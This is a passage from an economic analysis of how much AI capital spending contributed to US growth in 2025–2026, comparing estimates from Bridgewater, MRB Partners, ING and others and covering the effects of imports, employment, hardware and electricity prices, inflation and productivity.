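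The result could be too high or too low. The software and power categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI, while the calculation leaves out networking equipment.

### Bridgewater's estimates side by side

Bridgewater has published several estimates of AI's contribution to US growth, and they do not obviously measure the same thing.

| Date | What Bridgewater attributed growth to | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
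|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | AI | about a third of growth | – | – |
| 7 January 2026 | AI capex | – | 140 basis points | 150 basis points |
| February 2026 | technology investment | 50 basis points | 100 basis points | – |

Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a Macro Force* (2026) puts economic growth in 2025 at 2%. A third of that is about 67 basis points, but the 50 basis points Jensen gave in February are only a quarter. They would be a third only if the economy had grown by 1.5%.

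The January figures come from Buyside Digest's summary. Bridgewater's own listing confirms the paper's date and authors, but says only that AI capex was "set to significantly support US growth". Top1000funds' *Beyond the hype cycle*, an account of a sponsored conference session, is consistent with the summary and puts Bridgewater's estimate at more than 100 basis points in both 2026 and 2027. The article adds that a material part of the estimate comes from a few companies whose profits are unlikely to flow back into the economy. That estimate therefore includes those profits in some form, but the February text does not specify whether its own figure of 100 basis points also includes them.

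The drop from 140 to 100 is weak evidence that Bridgewater had become less optimistic, because the public texts do not define what the figures include. The July claim of a quarter of growth is about the whole world, so it cannot resolve the question either.

### The dispute over 2025

MRB Partners economist Bhide published a dissenting estimate in the same month as Bridgewater's January letter. GlobeSt (2026) reports that Bhide estimated AI added an average of about 90 basis points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, just under 40% of the total. Subtracting imported AI equipment reduced the contribution to 40–50 basis points, or 20–25% of growth. Bhide called it "simply not true" that GDP would have slumped without AI capex.

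Bhide's net estimate is almost the same as Jensen's 50 basis points, and Morningstar's, which Marcuard cites, is 40–60, so they mainly disagree about how to describe a contribution of that size. The co-CIOs wrote in January that spending on AI had "started to dominate growth", which is too strong a claim for spending that provided a quarter of it. But Bhide's finding that consumer spending contributed more does not prove much, because consumer spending makes up about two thirds of the American economy and is usually the largest contributor.

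Other economists' estimates of how much AI spending contributed to growth in 2025 ranged from almost none to nearly all of it. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated, without subtracting imports, that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Gizmodo reported that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at "basically zero".

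Economists disagreed on whether AI spending raised or lowered US growth in the last quarter of 2025. Soto and colleagues estimated that it added 0.75 percentage points before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). TD Securities, quoted in TMGM's *US GDP*, estimated that AI-related activity lowered growth by nearly 0.6 points. Nearly all of the disagreement is over imports, since TD estimated that the investment itself added about 0.7 points. TD subtracted a surge in semiconductor imports as well as computer imports.

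That quarter also shows why a share of growth can be misleading. The government first reported growth of 1.4% but had revised it to 0.2% by October, according to the chart in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The same 0.14-point contribution from AI spending is a tenth of the first figure and 70% of the second.

### The evidence for 2026

AI's contribution was larger in the first quarter of 2026. Soto and colleagues put it at 0.73 percentage points, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, so AI provided about 35% of that growth.

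In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, written for the bank ING, Knightley used several definitions of AI spending to estimate its share of US growth over the year to the second quarter. The broadest, which includes all information processing equipment, accounted for 50% of growth. That category also covers photocopiers and medical instruments, so Knightley preferred to count only computers and software, which gave 44%. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips left 36%, which Knightley rounded down to about a third because some of the spending had nothing to do with AI.

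Growth then rose to 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). AI investment was very strong, with investment in computers growing at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

But imports rose about as much. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and found that their net contribution to growth was close to zero. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations. Analysts at Euler calculated that AI equipment imports subtracted about 1.5 points from growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил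 рост ВВП США* (2026). They thought companies were buying partly to get ahead of a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December.

If so, AI's contribution may have been larger than Chinn's comparison suggests. Some of the equipment would have gone into warehouses first, where it counts toward GDP as inventories. James Hamilton noted in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories explained most of the difference from the previous quarter. Nobody has shown how much of that was AI equipment.

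The table gives the estimates in percentage points. Knightley estimated shares of growth, which are converted here by assuming the economy grew a little over 2% in the year to June.

| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRB Partners | Q1–Q3 2025, average | 0.9 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| TD Securities | Q4 2025 | about 0.7 | about −0.6 |
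| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | about 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Knightley | year to Q2 2026 | about 0.9 | about 0.75 |
| Chinn | Q3 2026 | – | close to zero |

Net of imports, none of these reaches the 1.0 points that Bridgewater forecast in February for 2026, let alone the 1.4 points it forecast in early January. So far the January estimate looks much too high, although Bridgewater may count things that the others leave out. The fourth quarter could also still raise the average, particularly if companies install equipment they imported over the summer.

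The import problem is likely to last, because the United States does not make most of this hardware. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. He also found that these imports had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3% (Fortune, 2026).

Marcuard cites a consensus forecast that hyperscaler capex will rise from 1.4% of US GDP in 2025 to 2.4% in 2026 and 3% from 2027 to 2029. The telecommunications boom peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and the housing boom at 6.6% in 2005. If capex stayed at 3% of GDP, it would grow only as fast as the economy. With GDP growing by 5% a year in dollar terms, capex would add just 0.15 percentage points a year to that growth before subtracting imports, even though spending would be at a record high.

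### Effects outside the investment figures

AI also affects growth through the stock market. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more, which economists call the *wealth effect*. Knightley estimated this effect from the $33 trillion increase in American households' financial assets since the release of ChatGPT. If households spend 1.5 cents of every extra dollar, that adds roughly $500 billion in spending over three and a half years, or about $36 billion a quarter.

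This probably overstates AI's part, since share prices would have risen somewhat without it. Steady extra spending of $36 billion a quarter also raises the level of GDP but does not keep adding to its growth. Still, the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, estimates in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* that AI capex and the spending it attributes to a stock market bubble together add over a percentage point to growth.

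The research firm BCA estimates that a 10% fall in US equity wealth could reduce consumption by 0.9% of GDP, according to Marcuard. A stock market crash could therefore slow the economy even if companies kept building AI infrastructure, which supports Jensen's description of AI as a "single point of failure".

But AI investment may displace other investment. Knightley found that other business investment fell year over year for six straight quarters through the first quarter of 2026. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argued that AI takes workers and materials away from other building projects. Baker also wrote that many people attribute most of the past year's roughly one-point rise in the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds to AI spending, but was not sure they were right.

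If a company builds a data center with electricians who would otherwise have wired an apartment block, the national accounts count the whole data center toward AI's contribution to growth, and the missing apartments show up as weakness in housing. AI's true effect is then smaller than its measured contribution. But the housing slump has other causes, including high mortgage rates and prices that many buyers cannot afford, so it is hard to tell how much homebuilding AI displaced.

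### Few workers per dollar

The claim that AI capex needs few workers per dollar is plausible, but it rests more on arithmetic than on job counts. Bridgewater estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $47 billion, of which only $6.2 billion goes to construction. If half the construction money went to workers who each cost their employer $120,000 a year, it would fund about 26,000 worker-years.

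About $25 billion of the project ends up in US GDP, so its builders do roughly one year of work per million dollars of GDP. The US economy as a whole employs about five people per million dollars. Counting engineers at Nvidia and workers in American transformer factories would raise the figure for data centers, but there would have to be about four of them for every builder to match the national figure.

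The cost breakdown comes from Bridgewater, and the wage figures are only illustrative. The workers are hard to count directly because official employment statistics do not separate electricians who wire data centers from those who wire hospitals.

Construction spending gives indirect evidence of how many jobs the boom has created. According to Knightley, data centers and power generation were the only kinds of construction where spending was still growing in the summer of 2026. Baker wrote that investment in structures other than data centers had been falling since the start of 2025. If many data center builders came from other building sites, the boom has created fewer new construction jobs than the number of people building data centers.

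Baker also cited widespread reports that businesses in different parts of the country could not find construction workers. These reported shortages fit the co-CIOs' description of demand as specialized and local, but deportations have also reduced the supply of workers.

The wider economy looks somewhat as the co-CIOs expected. GDP grew quickly in the third quarter, while Knightley had described household incomes as flat after inflation and consumer confidence as weak. The Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026) reports recent weakness in job growth but treats this as a sign of strain from volatile oil prices, so the weakness is not good evidence that AI capex is to blame.

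### Whether AI replaces workers

The AI build-out needs few workers, and AI itself could also take people's jobs. Jensen thought in June that the risk of AI displacing many more workers in 2026 was modest. In the Census Bureau survey Jensen used, fewer than 20% of American companies had used AI in the previous two weeks. More than 90% of those using it said it had not affected their employment in the past six months. Among the rest, more said it had increased their staff than reduced it. Jensen added that the shortage of compute slows displacement, because companies cannot replace people with AI they cannot get or afford.

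Layoff announcements are more worrying. Knightley reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found employers had cited AI in 112,713 job cuts, 24% of the total, and that it had been the most cited reason for five months in a row. These figures depend on what companies choose to say. Challenger noted that blaming AI can win over investors but puts off employees, which may make companies less candid in future.

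AI may be affecting young workers first. In July 2026 the unemployment rate was 9.7% for recent graduates aged 20 to 24 and 2.7% for all graduates. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects younger workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. New graduates usually have higher unemployment than experienced ones, though. LinkedIn reports that entry-level hiring has fallen 17%, but it measures from 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so some of the decline must have other causes.

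### Computers, phones and electricity

The co-CIOs' prediction about prices was most accurate for hardware. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter.

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI companies competing with ordinary buyers. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. New factories take years to build, so for now phone and computer makers must bid against each other for the rest. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14%, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

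The rise in the average price overstates how much more a particular phone costs, because cheap models are disappearing. IDC expects companies to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. If a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $850, its average price is $500. If it stops selling the cheap one, the average rises to $850 although no price has changed, and people who could only afford the cheap one can no longer buy a phone there.

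Electricity prices depend on the region, as Jensen expected in February. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and in Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year starting in June 2026. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for the year starting in June 2025 to data centers. These payments are only part of an electricity bill, and PJM expected the latest increase to add 1–5% to some customers' bills. Fuel costs and repairs to old power lines also raise electricity prices in places with and without data centers.

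Consumer prices overall have risen much more slowly. In the BEA release, inflation was 2.1% across everything households buy and 2.5% excluding food and energy. Households do not buy servers, and they spend only a small part of their budgets on phones and computers. If phones and computers made up 1% of household spending and became 20% more expensive in a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to inflation.

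Prices rose faster for businesses and governments than for households. BEA's price index for all domestic purchases, which covers all three groups, rose at a 2.7% rate. Since household spending is about two thirds of the total, prices for everything else must have risen by about 4%. This other spending includes AI hardware, but also tanks, office buildings and teachers' salaries.

### Tariffs and the oil shock

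Tariffs probably explain little of the rise in hardware prices. The Trump administration has shielded many AI-related inputs from its broad tariffs, Axios reports. IDC's forecast also covers phones sold worldwide, and American tariffs apply only to those imported into the United States. The polysilicon tariff came too late to raise third-quarter prices directly, though companies may have pushed prices higher by stockpiling ahead of it.

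The war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz were a serious source of inflation in 2026 that AI did not cause. They raised prices mainly through fuel. Bridgewater treated the strait as part of modern mercantilism, in which countries use their control of choke points as a weapon. Prices excluding food and energy were still rising by 2.5% in the third quarter. Fuel is not counted in that figure, but it can raise it indirectly, for example through the cost of deliveries and flights.

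AI has therefore largely caused the high prices of memory and computers and partly caused high electricity prices, but it has not caused high gasoline prices. The co-CIOs warned in January that inflation from the build-out could get out of control before productivity improved. By the third quarter, inflation had not got out of control, at least for consumers.

### Productivity has not caught up

Higher productivity would eventually offset these price pressures, but there is no clear sign that AI has raised it yet. Soto and colleagues divided industries into three groups by how much AI could affect their work. Productivity appears to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were already transforming work, the most exposed industries should have begun to pull further ahead.

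Experiments with individual workers find gains, but they often measure a single task. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a programmer's week and AI halves that time. The week's work then takes 15% less time. If another team reviews the code and is already at full capacity, the company releases no more software than before.

The build-out can also make productivity look better than it is. In an economy of 1,000 workers who each produce $150,000 a year, a new data center that adds $3 million to GDP and employs three people would raise output per worker by 1.7%, even if the original 1,000 worked exactly as before and nobody used AI. Fast GDP growth with weak hiring is therefore not enough to show that AI has made workers more productive.

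Forecasts of AI's eventual effect on productivity differ widely. Marcuard cites an OECD estimate that AI could raise productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries like the United States. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a gain of no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. On an annual basis, even the lowest OECD figure is roughly six times Acemoglu's highest. Electricity and computers were also slow to raise productivity, so the lack of a gain by 2026 does not refute the optimists.

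The Kenan Institute reports that Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, has endorsed the view that AI will raise productivity or is already doing so. If he is right, the Fed can keep interest rates lower than it otherwise would. But if the Fed acts on this view several years before the gains arrive, it could leave rates too low, which is the mistake Bridgewater's co-CIOs feared in January.
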